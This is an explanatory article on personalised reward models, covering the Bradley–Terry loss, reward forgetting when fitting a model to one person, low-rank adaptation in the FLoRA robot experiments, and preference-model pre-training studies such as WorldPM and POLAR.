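# Personalised reward models and the loss of general preference ability

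## What a reward model learns and how it is fitted to one person

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. AI developers use that number to train or steer the language model that writes the responses, called the policy. Most reward models learn from the pooled judgements of many people. A personalised reward model learns the preferences of one person or group, and developers often make one by further training a general reward model on a small set of that person's or group's choices. This can cause reward forgetting, in which the model gets worse at judgements that nearly everyone shares, such as that a correct answer is better than a wrong one.

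Developers train reward models because good answers are hard to specify in advance. For qualities such as tone and safety, there is rarely one correct response that a language model could imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

### Structure and training data

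A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next word from a large body of text. The network turns its input text into a long list of numbers, and a final layer converts that list into probabilities for the next word. To build a reward model, developers replace the final layer with a scoring head, usually a single linear layer that multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results. Liu and colleagues give the length of the list as 4,096 in LLaMA 7B, an open model used in several of the experiments on personalisation. The head therefore has about 4,096 weights, compared with about seven billion in the rest of the network. Training normally adjusts both. The reward model's ability to judge text depends almost entirely on the weights of the original network, which later fine-tuning can also change.

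The training data consist of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. OpenAI collected such data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors and used 33,000 prompts for the reward model. A contractor ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

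### The Bradley–Terry loss

To turn choices into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(chosen over rejected) = σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−))

Here x is the prompt, y+ the chosen response, y− the rejected one and r the score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the chosen response pulls ahead. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

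loss = −log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−))

*Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) includes a question about the most valuable films. Suppose someone at a film seminar chooses an answer about acting and cinematography over one about box-office returns, and the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 0.69 probability that the person prefers the first answer, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, with larger adjustments the more wrong the model was. Once the gap reaches 2, the loss is 0.13 and the pair has little further effect on training.

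The formula uses only the difference between two scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 3 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt. The loss also covers only the pairs in the training set, so if those pairs are all about films, no term in the loss keeps the model's scores on medical questions from changing.

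Too many passes over the same pairs cause overfitting, in which the model fits chance patterns in the training data. The usual practice is a single pass, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; not the survey of the same title by Liu and colleagues).

The standard measure of a reward model is preference accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. The highest achievable accuracy in practice is well below 100% because people disagree. The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI's reward models reached 72.4% on contractors whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% on contractors whose choices were not. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that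 a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for picking the best of several finished answers, but can do worse than a less accurate one when used for reinforcement learning.

### How the score changes what the language model writes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and a reference policy, normally the model before this stage. The divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. Developers penalise this movement because the reward model is reliable only on text like its training data, and a policy that drifts far from the reference can get high scores for bad answers. Under the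 optimal policy, the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times e^(r/β), where r is its reward. When β is small, a small difference in reward can therefore cause a large change in behaviour.

Best-of-n selection leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes n candidate responses, and the user receives the one that the reward model scores highest. This too moves the output away from what the policy would normally write, by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5 when n is 405. A larger n makes it more likely that the selected response is one the reward model has overrated. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models with n up to 405. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored its own selections higher than the other two scored theirs, but a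 separate reward model that stood in for human judgement rated the Bradley–Terry selections lowest.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without an explicit reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the ideal RLHF solution to express the reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and this difference goes into the Bradley–Terry loss. Because the policy serves as its own reward model, any damage from narrow preference data falls on the model that writes the answers.

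### Why a single reward averages over disagreement

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the person who made the choice, so the model has to give each answer one score even when two people choose differently between the same two answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes a case in which 60% of annotators prefer direct responses and 40% prefer nuanced caveats. The loss is smallest when σ of the gap between the two scores equals 0.6, which puts the direct answer ahead by 0.41. The model therefore always ranks the direct answer first, even for the 40% who prefer caveats.

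Training the policy then widens the difference. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the formula above multiplies the odds of the direct answer by about 58, so the trained policy gives it 98% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that many developers also reduce the labels for each pair to the majority's choice before training, which removes the preference of the 40% from the data.

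With more than two answers, the majority's favourite may not get the highest reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any response any score. Suppose the 60% rank a blunt answer first, a short answer with one caveat second and a long hedged answer last, while the 40% rank the short answer first, the long one second and the blunt one last. The blunt answer wins 60% of its comparisons and the short one wins 70%, so the short one gets the highest reward even though most people prefer the blunt one. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive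 ones.

Pairwise choices also don't record how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but students who need the grant lose information that determines whether they can afford college. More data of the same kind would not help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can reliably recover the ranking of responses by average benefit from such pairs without information about who made each choice.

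How much this matters depends on how much people disagree. OpenAI measured a small drop between familiar and unfamiliar contractors, which suggests that a shared reward works tolerably well on many everyday prompts. But those contractors all came from one hired pool, and they resemble one another more than the users of a global product do.

### Three ways to fit a reward model to a person

The simplest method gives each user their own weights, either by training a separate reward model on that person's preference pairs or by continuing to train a general one on them. Low-rank adaptation does this with fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small matrix product that adds to them. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) splits that product into one matrix that all users share and another for each individual. These methods can fit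 a person closely, but Cai, Li and colleagues warn in *One Adapts to Any* (2026) that they overfit when a person has supplied only a few choices.

*User information in the input.* All users share one set of weights, and the score becomes r(x, y, u), where u represents information about the user. It may be an identifier, a written description, some past choices or a learned list of numbers. A new user requires no retraining. But Cai and colleagues argue that this method depends on the quality of that information, and a handful of past choices may not be enough to tell one person from another.

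*A user-specific mix of shared reward functions.* The model learns K shared functions, φ_1 to φ_K, that each score a response, and each user has a set of weights for combining the scores: r_u(x, y) = w_1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_K φ_K(x, y). *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives conciseness and formality as examples of what such functions might measure. Suppose one answer scores 2.0 for conciseness and 0.5 for formality, and another scores 0.5 and 1.5. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the answers' rewards are 1.7 and 0.7, so the user prefers the first. For a user with the weights reversed, the rewards are 0.8 and 1.3, so that user prefers the second. Fitting the model to a new person means estimating their K weights, and the shared functions can stay as they are.

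Reward forgetting is most direct in the first method, because training on the personal pairs can change the weights that encode the general judgements. Freezing those weights preserves the originals, but the added matrix can still change the scores on any prompt.

### Damaged judgement and faithful disagreement

Cheng and colleagues define general preferences as those that satisfy universal human values, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Personal preferences, which they call customised, are specific to a group of people or a situation. The situation can matter as much as the person. For example, someone who wants an analysis of the acting at a film seminar may want revenue figures for the same films at a business event. The two kinds overlap, since a person with unusual tastes generally still wants an answer that makes sense.

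*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates shared from personal preferences in models that mix shared reward functions. Each user's weights on those functions are written as w_u = w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ describes what the population has in common and δ_u describes how the user departs from it. Ordinary fine-tuning stores both kinds of preference in the same model weights, so researchers have to infer from test results what the personal data changed.

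They usually do so by measuring preference accuracy on a general test before and after the personal training. A lower score has two possible explanations, and both appear in *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025). One of the paper's datasets contains eight simulated users, each of which is an existing reward model. One of these users agrees with the majority's choice only 33% of the time. A personalised reward model that worked as intended and copied this user perfectly would score 33% on a test with majority labels, which is worse than guessing.

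Another of their datasets describes users who want different levels of expertise, amounts of information and styles in an answer. When the team fine-tuned a general reward model on such users' preferences, the model did worse on the reasoning and safety parts of RewardBench, a public test for reward models. Dong and colleagues call this kind of decline the personalisation tax. Wanting brief or expert-level answers is no reason to prefer bad reasoning, so the lower reasoning score most likely reflects damage to the model's general ability. The safety result is harder to interpret, because a user may want a less cautious assistant.

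Asking the person to judge some of the general test pairs would help to separate the two explanations. If the reward model differs from the majority but matches the person, it has learned where the person disagrees with the majority, but if it differs from both, the training has probably damaged it. Small differences between the model's and the person's judgements would still prove little, because people are not fully consistent. Dong and colleagues think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9 on the reliability scale that psychologists use for surveys.

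## How a few narrow comparisons overwrite a general reward: the drawer-closing robot

A single honest choice can cause reward forgetting, because the Bradley–Terry loss falls with any weight change that raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, whatever else that change affects. A reward model with three weights is enough to show this.

### An illustration with three weights

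The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reward model rates each response for accuracy, safety and humour, multiplies the ratings by weights of 2, 2 and 0, and adds them up. A user compares two responses and picks the one that is 1 point less accurate, equally safe and 2 points funnier. The difference in ratings between the chosen and the rejected response, d, is (−1, 0, +2). The chosen response therefore scores 2 lower overall, since 2 × (−1) + 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = −2, and the model gives a probability of σ(−2), or 0.12, that the user would pick it.

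Training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For this loss, one step is:

new weights = old weights + step size × (1 − p) × d

Here p is the probability the model gave to the user's choice. With a step size of 1, the update adds 0.88 times d to the weights, which become about (1.12, 2, 1.76). The user's choice now leads by 2.40. The humour weight has gone up, as it should, but the accuracy weight has fallen by almost half.

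Now take a general pair, in which nearly everyone prefers a response that is 1 point more accurate and 1 point less funny than the other. The difference is (1, 0, −1). Before the step, the model scored the more accurate response 2 higher. Afterwards the margin is 1.12 − 1.76 = −0.64, so the model ranks the less accurate response first.

If training could change only the humour weight, the weights would become (2, 2, 1.76). The user's choice would lead by 1.52, and the general pair would keep a margin of 0.24. But a second step on the same comparison would raise the humour weight to 2.12 and reverse the ranking of the general pair.

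Weights of (2, 2, 1.2) also fit the user's choice and keep a comfortable margin of 0.8 on the general pair. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the user would generally give up accuracy for a joke or merely enjoys jokes. The weights after the full step are more damaging, but their loss is lower, at 0.09 compared with 0.51 for (2, 2, 1.2), because a wider gap always means a lower loss.

### Why narrow data leaves so much open

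Personal comparisons contain no information about most of the qualities a general reward model has learned to judge. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. In the illustration, the safety weight stayed at 2 because the two responses were equally safe. But a neural network has no separate weight for safety. The same weights contribute to many judgements, so an adjustment that favours funny answers may also change how the model scores unsafe ones.

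Accidental correlations between qualities make the problem worse. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) analyses a reward that weights two qualities, such as truthfulness and following instructions, by α and 1 − α. If one response is better on both, people choose it whatever α is, so only pairs in which each response is better on one quality help to determine α. When the two qualities follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is half when ρ is 0 but only 14% when ρ is 0.9. Out of 200 comparisons, about 29 would then help to determine α, and a few odd choices among them could shift the estimate considerably.

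*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward model trained on comparisons of a simulated robot arm bringing a spoon to a patient's mouth. In nearly all the examples, the spoon approached from the front, so the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth predicted the preferences about as well as the true distance did. The reward model relied on the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. The model ranked 97.6% of the test pairs correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward.

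Tien and colleagues trained these reward models from scratch, so there was no earlier knowledge to forget. They also used 52,326 comparisons, far more than any one person would supply. A small dataset makes accidental correlations more likely, but collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not remove them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) increased the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 for each of two simulated robot tasks. The standard reward models improved slightly and then levelled off, which the paper attributes to the extra examples reinforcing the same misleading features. Comparisons that separate the correlated qualities would help more than a larger number of similar ones.

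### The drawer-closing robot

*FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) studied a reward model that already had a skill it could lose. The main example is a simulated robot arm that closes a drawer. The reward model takes the current state of the scene and the arm's next action and returns a score. People or programs compare two 50-step clips, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses the sum of the scores over each clip. The network is small, with three hidden layers of 256 units.

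The team first trained the reward model on 5,000 comparisons about closing the drawer, then adapted it with 200 comparisons from a simulated user who wanted the arm to work from the right-hand side. A program labelled these 200 comparisons, with an error rate of about 10%, using the sum of the original drawer-closing reward and a style reward that is negative whenever the arm is on the left. The simulated user still wanted the drawer closed, so a model that lost the ability to judge drawer closing would not be representing the user's preferences faithfully.

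Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, badly damaged the reward model. Marta and colleagues mapped the situations that the original robot encountered and coloured each by its reward. After fine-tuning, only a narrow region still received a high reward, and the values had deteriorated over a large part of the map. A robot trained on this reward learned to avoid the left side at the expense of closing the drawer. It might, for example, push against the table from the right. The team called this catastrophic reward forgetting.

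### Low-rank adaptation

Their remedy was low-rank adaptation. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W₀, with d rows and k columns. With W₀ frozen, the adapted matrix is:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B A

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and α controls the strength of the addition (this is not the α from the correlation example). Training changes only A and B. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the adapted model initially gives the same scores as the original.

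Marta and colleagues used a rank of 16 and set α/r to 1. A 256-by-256 weight matrix has 65,536 weights, whereas A and B together have 8,192, or one eighth as many. Their product can shift the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions out of 256, which makes it less able to fit chance patterns in the 200 comparisons. The reduction is much larger in a language model, where using rank 16 for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix means training less than 1% as many weights.

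This restriction is weaker than the one in the illustration, where someone had decided in advance that the user's choice could change only the humour weight. The low-rank method learns its 16 directions during training, and they may affect accuracy or safety too. Developers can remove the product to recover the original reward, or vary α to adjust the product's influence. In tests on a simulated running robot, a higher α made the robot follow the desired style more and the original task less.

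### Results against three alternatives

The team compared their method, FLoRA, with full fine-tuning and two other approaches. *SURF* (2022) gets more out of few comparisons by letting the reward model label additional pairs when its confidence is above a threshold, and by cropping the clips to create further examples. Co-training mixes the original comparisons with the new ones, much like the replay that researchers have tried with language-model rewards. For each approach, the team trained robots on the adapted reward and measured their performance on the original task and on the new style separately.

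| Task and number of new comparisons | Measure | FLoRA | SURF | Co-training | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer, 200 | Original task | 3,576 | 3,506 | 2,432 | 2,971 |
| | Style | −94 | −126 | −29 | −18 |
| Closing a drawer, 400 | Original task | 4,622 | 4,203 | 3,663 | 3,412 |
| | Style | −3.9 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −10.7 |
| Pressing a button, 200 | Original task | 1,044 | 738 | 1,035 | 210 |
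| | Style | −13 | −21 | −4.9 | −22 |

The values are averages over five runs. Higher is better, and the best possible style score is 0.

With 400 comparisons about the drawer, FLoRA beat full fine-tuning on both measures. With 200, FLoRA kept more of the original task but learned much less of the style, so part of its apparent protection came from adapting less. The runs also varied widely. The reported spread was 927 for FLoRA and 854 for full fine-tuning, both larger than the gap of 605 between their averages on the original task. A robot can also score well on style without being useful, because an arm that stays on the right scores 0 whether or not it touches the drawer.

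Marta and colleagues report that FLoRA's combined reward, the original task plus the style, was on average 19.46% higher than that of the other methods. They say the advantage is clearest in the drawer task. But task scores there run into the thousands and style scores mostly into the tens, so the sum mainly reflects how well each method preserved the original task and obscures FLoRA's weak style score with 200 comparisons.

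The evidence that full fine-tuning causes forgetting is firmer. The team tested six simulated tasks, each with two amounts of data, and full fine-tuning scored lowest on the original task in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was the drawer task with 200 comparisons, where co-training did worse.

That result for co-training is surprising because it had the original data to learn from. FLoRA used none of those data but scored higher on the original task in 11 of the 12 cases, although co-training had the better style score in seven. Co-training still adjusted all the weights, and its success may depend on the ratio of old to new comparisons, so these results do not rule out a better mixture. SURF came closer to FLoRA's performance, and combining the two worked better than using either alone on the drawer task with 200 comparisons, scoring 3,945 on the original task.

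Comparing the reward functions directly gives a similar result. The EPIC distance measures how far apart two rewards are, ignoring differences that cannot affect which behaviour is best. For the drawer task, the distance from the original reward was 0.216 with FLoRA, 0.257 with SURF, 0.311 with co-training and 0.327 with full fine-tuning. Some distance is necessary, because an unchanged reward could not reflect the new style.

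The team also tried the adapted rewards on physical robots. A four-legged robot that could follow a person learned from 100 comparisons to stay on one side of them. It reached the right position in 65% of 20 trials with FLoRA, 75% with SURF and 10% with full fine-tuning. SURF was more dangerous than FLoRA, though, since the robot had to activate its collision avoidance in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for FLoRA. A real robot arm, adapted to close a drawer slowly, pushed it in by 2.58 cm on average with FLoRA and by 0.05 cm with full fine-tuning. No method closed the drawer completely, because the real drawer's spring behaved differently from the simulated one. The preference labels in these tests were also synthetic.

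### From small control networks to language models

Language reward models use the same Bradley–Terry loss, so their training comparisons leave the same kind of ambiguity. The low-rank formula is also the same. But the size of the effect may be very different, because the drawer model covered only one task and had about 131,000 weights between its hidden layers, compared with billions in a language reward model. The robot experiments also measured forgetting mainly through the behaviour of a newly trained robot, whereas most work on language reward models measures preference accuracy.

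Experiments on language models, rather than reward models, suggest that low-rank adaptation usually reduces forgetting. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) trained models on programming and mathematics and then tested their earlier abilities. After training on programming instructions, a model adapted with a rank of 64 scored 0.509 on those tests, while a fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414. The rank mattered, and in mathematics a model with a rank of 256 forgot nearly as much as a fully fine-tuned one.

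Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that low-rank adaptation forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates, which make each training step larger. They traced the forgetting to what they call intruder dimensions, which are directions that strongly affect the output of the adapted weight matrices but barely resemble any in the original matrices. Shrinking the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix of a model trained on mathematics cut forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%.

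Experiments that train a model on several tasks in sequence have given conflicting results on whether low-rank adaptation reduces forgetting. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that BERT, a small language model from 2018, lost an average of 19.9 percentage points on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with low-rank adaptation. But final accuracy across tasks was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with low-rank adaptation, so low-rank adaptation reduced forgetting but also weakened learning. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that low-rank adaptation caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning in RoBERTa, a similar model, on a sequence of six tasks. They merged each low-rank product into the main weights before starting the next task, and the intruder dimensions accumulated. A personalised reward model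 that merged in each new batch of a user's choices this way might run the same risk, which is a reason to keep the personal weights separate from the shared ones.

Low-rank adaptation has not prevented forgetting in language reward models. Dong and colleagues measured a personalisation tax in models trained with low-rank adaptation at rank 16, the same rank the robot team used.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) describes the closest counterpart to the drawer experiment. Puri and Prakash trained a strong reward model with eight billion weights on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair labelled as better. They then tested the model on 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice in eight fields, including law and finance. The original model never preferred the harmful answer. After the politeness training, it did so in 9.5% of pairs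 with low-rank adaptation (rank 32) and in 19.4% with full fine-tuning.

These percentages don't show most of the damage. With low-rank adaptation, the sound answer's average lead fell from 37.06 to 2.98, so many rankings that were still correct were much easier to overturn. The scoring head's input for each answer is a vector, and the vectors for sound and harmful answers were about 28 degrees apart before training but only 4 degrees apart afterwards. The scoring head itself hardly changed. Training on the politeness pairs had altered the part of the network that distinguishes good advice from bad, even though every answer in those pairs was sound.

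Accidental correlations may explain some of the wrong choices. The politer answers were 29% longer, contained 37% more hedging words, and tended to leave out specific details such as possible causes of a symptom. After training, the model's scores depended more on hedging, and the harmful answers in the test happened to contain more hedging on average. On a separate set of 800 pairs about broad, open-ended questions, the model trained with low-rank adaptation preferred the harmful answer only 0.1% of the time. Puri and Prakash ran most of their configurations only once and used only synthetic text, so the exact rates are uncertain. A politeness label is also a simpler preference than a real person's.

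## Training on broad comparisons first: preference model pre-training

Low-rank adaptation limits how much a small set of comparisons can change a reward model. Another approach is to train the model on millions of broader comparisons first, so that it has less to learn from the small set. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed this extra stage in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) and called it preference model pre-training.

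### From forum votes to a small preference set

The training has three stages. A language model first learns to predict text. It then learns from millions of public comparisons to score text. Finally, it trains on a small set of the preferences the developers care about. Askell and colleagues did this with models of 13 million to 52 billion weights, using 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first stage.

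The second stage used judgements that website users had already made, so the comparisons were cheap to collect. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million pairs. The team gave each answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted it. They then paired answers with different scores, and the higher-scoring answer counted as better. Among answers that were not accepted, one with 15 upvotes scores 4 and can be paired with one with 3 upvotes, which scores 2. Answers with 6 and 7 upvotes both score 3, so they cannot form a pair. Another 1.1 million pairs came from Reddit discussions that differed only in the last comment, where the comment with more upvotes counted as better. Wikipedia supplied 1.4 million pairs from edits that reversed suspected vandalism.

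For the third stage, the team used seven datasets: human rankings of summaries, a multiple-choice test of common sense called HellaSwag, and five sets of ethical judgements. With 500 training pairs, preference model pre-training clearly raised average accuracy in models with more than about a billion weights but did not help smaller ones. The large models still benefited with 5,000 pairs, but less. This favours personalisation, because one person is far more likely to supply 500 comparisons than 5,000, although none of the seven datasets recorded one person's tastes.

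### Adding an imitation loss

The ranking loss alone gave disappointing results. It helped when the final dataset was very small, but with more data the model ended up worse than one that had skipped the second stage. Askell and colleagues therefore added an imitation loss:

loss = ranking loss + μ × imitation loss

The ranking loss is the Bradley–Terry loss. The imitation loss is the usual next-word loss on the better text in each pair, over both the question and the answer. The team set the weight of the imitation loss, μ, to 1.

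They compared four kinds of second stage: none, ranking loss only, imitation loss only, and both. Imitation loss alone did about as well as no second stage, which is unsurprising because it only continues the original language training. The combination consistently did better than either loss alone, so the gain did not come just from training on more text.

Askell and colleagues suspect that ranking alone teaches the model shortcuts, such as judging a text by its length or by how often certain words appear. Predicting the text requires more meaningful features, and both losses train the same network. They did not test this explanation directly, but later evidence fits it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *WorldPM* that a reward model in the early stages of training on forum votes judged 82% of pairs correctly when the chosen answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. Its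 accuracy on pairs with a shorter chosen answer rose slowly as it saw more data. Cheng and colleagues (2023) examined whether the imitation loss also protects earlier judgements.

### Replacing rankings with labels

Askell and colleagues also changed the form of the comparisons, in a step they called binarisation. Wherever text A had beaten text B, they replaced that pair with two new ones:

GOOD: A over BAD: A

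BAD: B over GOOD: B

Each new pair contains two copies of the same text, one with the label GOOD in front and the other with BAD, so the model has to learn which label fits. The ranking loss never compares A with B, and the model doesn't have to place all the texts on one scale.

Binarisation raised accuracy by an average of about 5 percentage points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and 2 points after fine-tuning on 5,000, although the gains varied widely between datasets. The result surprised some of the team, since a reward model's purpose is to rank. They think the final task may need a very different ranking, so the model has to "unscramble" the one it has learned. For example, a model that has learned to favour long technical answers would have to undo some of that preference to judge short summaries.

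They tested this explanation by training models to learn a random ranking of 676 two-letter symbols from pairs. They first trained models on an altered version of the ranking, made by swapping randomly chosen symbols 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. Forty swaps affect about 11% of the symbols, and 640 affect about 85%. The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more examples a model needed to learn the final one. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, it learned more slowly than a model with no earlier training. A model that had first learned only which symbols were in the top half did about as well as one first trained on the ranking with 40 swaps.

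A general stage therefore helps personalisation most when a person largely agrees with the general ranking. To fit the simulated user who mostly disagreed with the majority, a model would have to unlearn much of what it learned in the general stage, and that stage might even slow the fitting down. Most people disagree with the majority on fewer points, but training a model on those points can still damage its other judgements, as the politeness training did.

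Askell and colleagues did not measure this kind of damage. They set aside 59,000 Stack Exchange pairs, but used them to test the second stage. After the third stage, they tested each model on its new task. A model could therefore have become better at judging summaries and worse at judging Stack Exchange answers without these tests showing it. The learning rate in the third stage was a tenth of that in the second, which probably limited any loss.

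### What more votes improve

*WorldPM* examined the effect of enlarging the second stage. Wang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba and Fudan University trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion weights on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. They used the Bradley–Terry loss without an imitation loss and tested the models on other kinds of data throughout training.

With more data, models of all three sizes got steadily better at detecting answers that were well written but wrong or irrelevant. On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on every test, while the smallest improved on none.

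On all three sets of subjective judgements, by contrast, the loss soon stopped falling or even rose. The sets were choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models; expert ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset; and GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness.

Wang, Lin and colleagues think style is part of the reason. With more training, their models relied less on length and formatting, but those features still influenced the Chatbot Arena visitors and GPT-4. After a statistical correction for style, the largest model did better than the middle one on most of the subjective data, but more training pairs still brought no improvement. The correction made little difference on the expert ratings, so style cannot be the whole explanation. Pooling any number of votes also still gives only an average preference.

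The average also differs between communities. In *ComPO* (2024), the same two comments on the same post receive very different numbers of upvotes in a liberal and a conservative Reddit forum. To model communities using such differences, *ValueScope* (2024) started with a model trained on 133 million examples from Reddit and fine-tuned it separately for each forum. The subject seems to matter less than the community. In *WorldPM*, a model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics forum scored 83.3% on RewardBench, compared with 84.4% for one trained on all the site's subjects. A model trained on the same number of pairs from Reddit scored 77.0%, and one trained on pairs from Quora, another question-and-answer site, scored 69.0%.

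Extra votes did not directly improve subjective judgement, but they made later fine-tuning more effective. The team fine-tuned the largest model on three preference datasets, with and without the earlier forum stage. The table gives the model's style-adjusted percentage accuracy without that stage, then with it.

| Test | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs |
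|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena choices | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Correct mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Correct code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Detecting flawed answers | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |

The gains were usually largest with the smallest dataset, as in the 2021 experiments. They were much smaller for people's choices than for mathematics, which may be partly because people disagree with each other.

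These tests covered far more than the fine-tuning data, so they are better evidence about general preference ability than the 2021 results. They also show a sign of forgetting. Before fine-tuning, *WorldPM* was right about 90% of the time on a test that inserts factual errors into chat answers. After fine-tuning, the largest model scored between 79% and 85%, depending on the dataset. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may easily disrupt simple features. All three datasets were much broader than one person's choices would be, so even fairly general data can damage something the model learned in the earlier stage.

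### General stages without a fixed ranking

Binarisation makes the early ranking less rigid. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, went further and removed human preferences from the general stage. They argue that a standard for ranking answers often has an opposite that reverses the order, so no list of standards could serve every purpose. Their method, POLAR, gives a model a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and trains it to score the candidate higher when it came from the same language model as the reference. POLAR uses human rankings only in the next stage, where the best of three answers serves as the reference and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst.

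This pre-training becomes more effective with scale. Across models with 50 million to a billion weights, the loss was proportional to N^(−0.0425), where N is the number of weights, so a model ten times larger has a loss about 9% lower. But that loss measures how well the model tells sources apart, and is weak evidence of how well it predicts anyone's preferences. When Dou and colleagues left out the pre-training, the reward model remained competitive at predicting people's rankings but was less useful for reinforcement learning. A language model trained with the full seven-billion-weight POLAR model averaged 63.2 on 20 benchmarks, compared with 60.8 when the reward model had no such pre-training and 56.5 before any reinforcement learning. Unlike ordinary reward models, POLAR needs a reference answer for every prompt.

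In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to write both answers to a prompt, using pairs of answers without preference labels. They then trained it on general preferences to identify the better answer. After training on 3,000 further comparisons of summaries, it reached 75.6% accuracy on that task, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on 92,000. This seems to conflict with the 2021 finding that imitation alone brought no benefit, but the two results are not directly comparable because *GRAM* learned from two answers at a time and chooses between them by predicting a word, "A" or "B", instead of using a scoring head.

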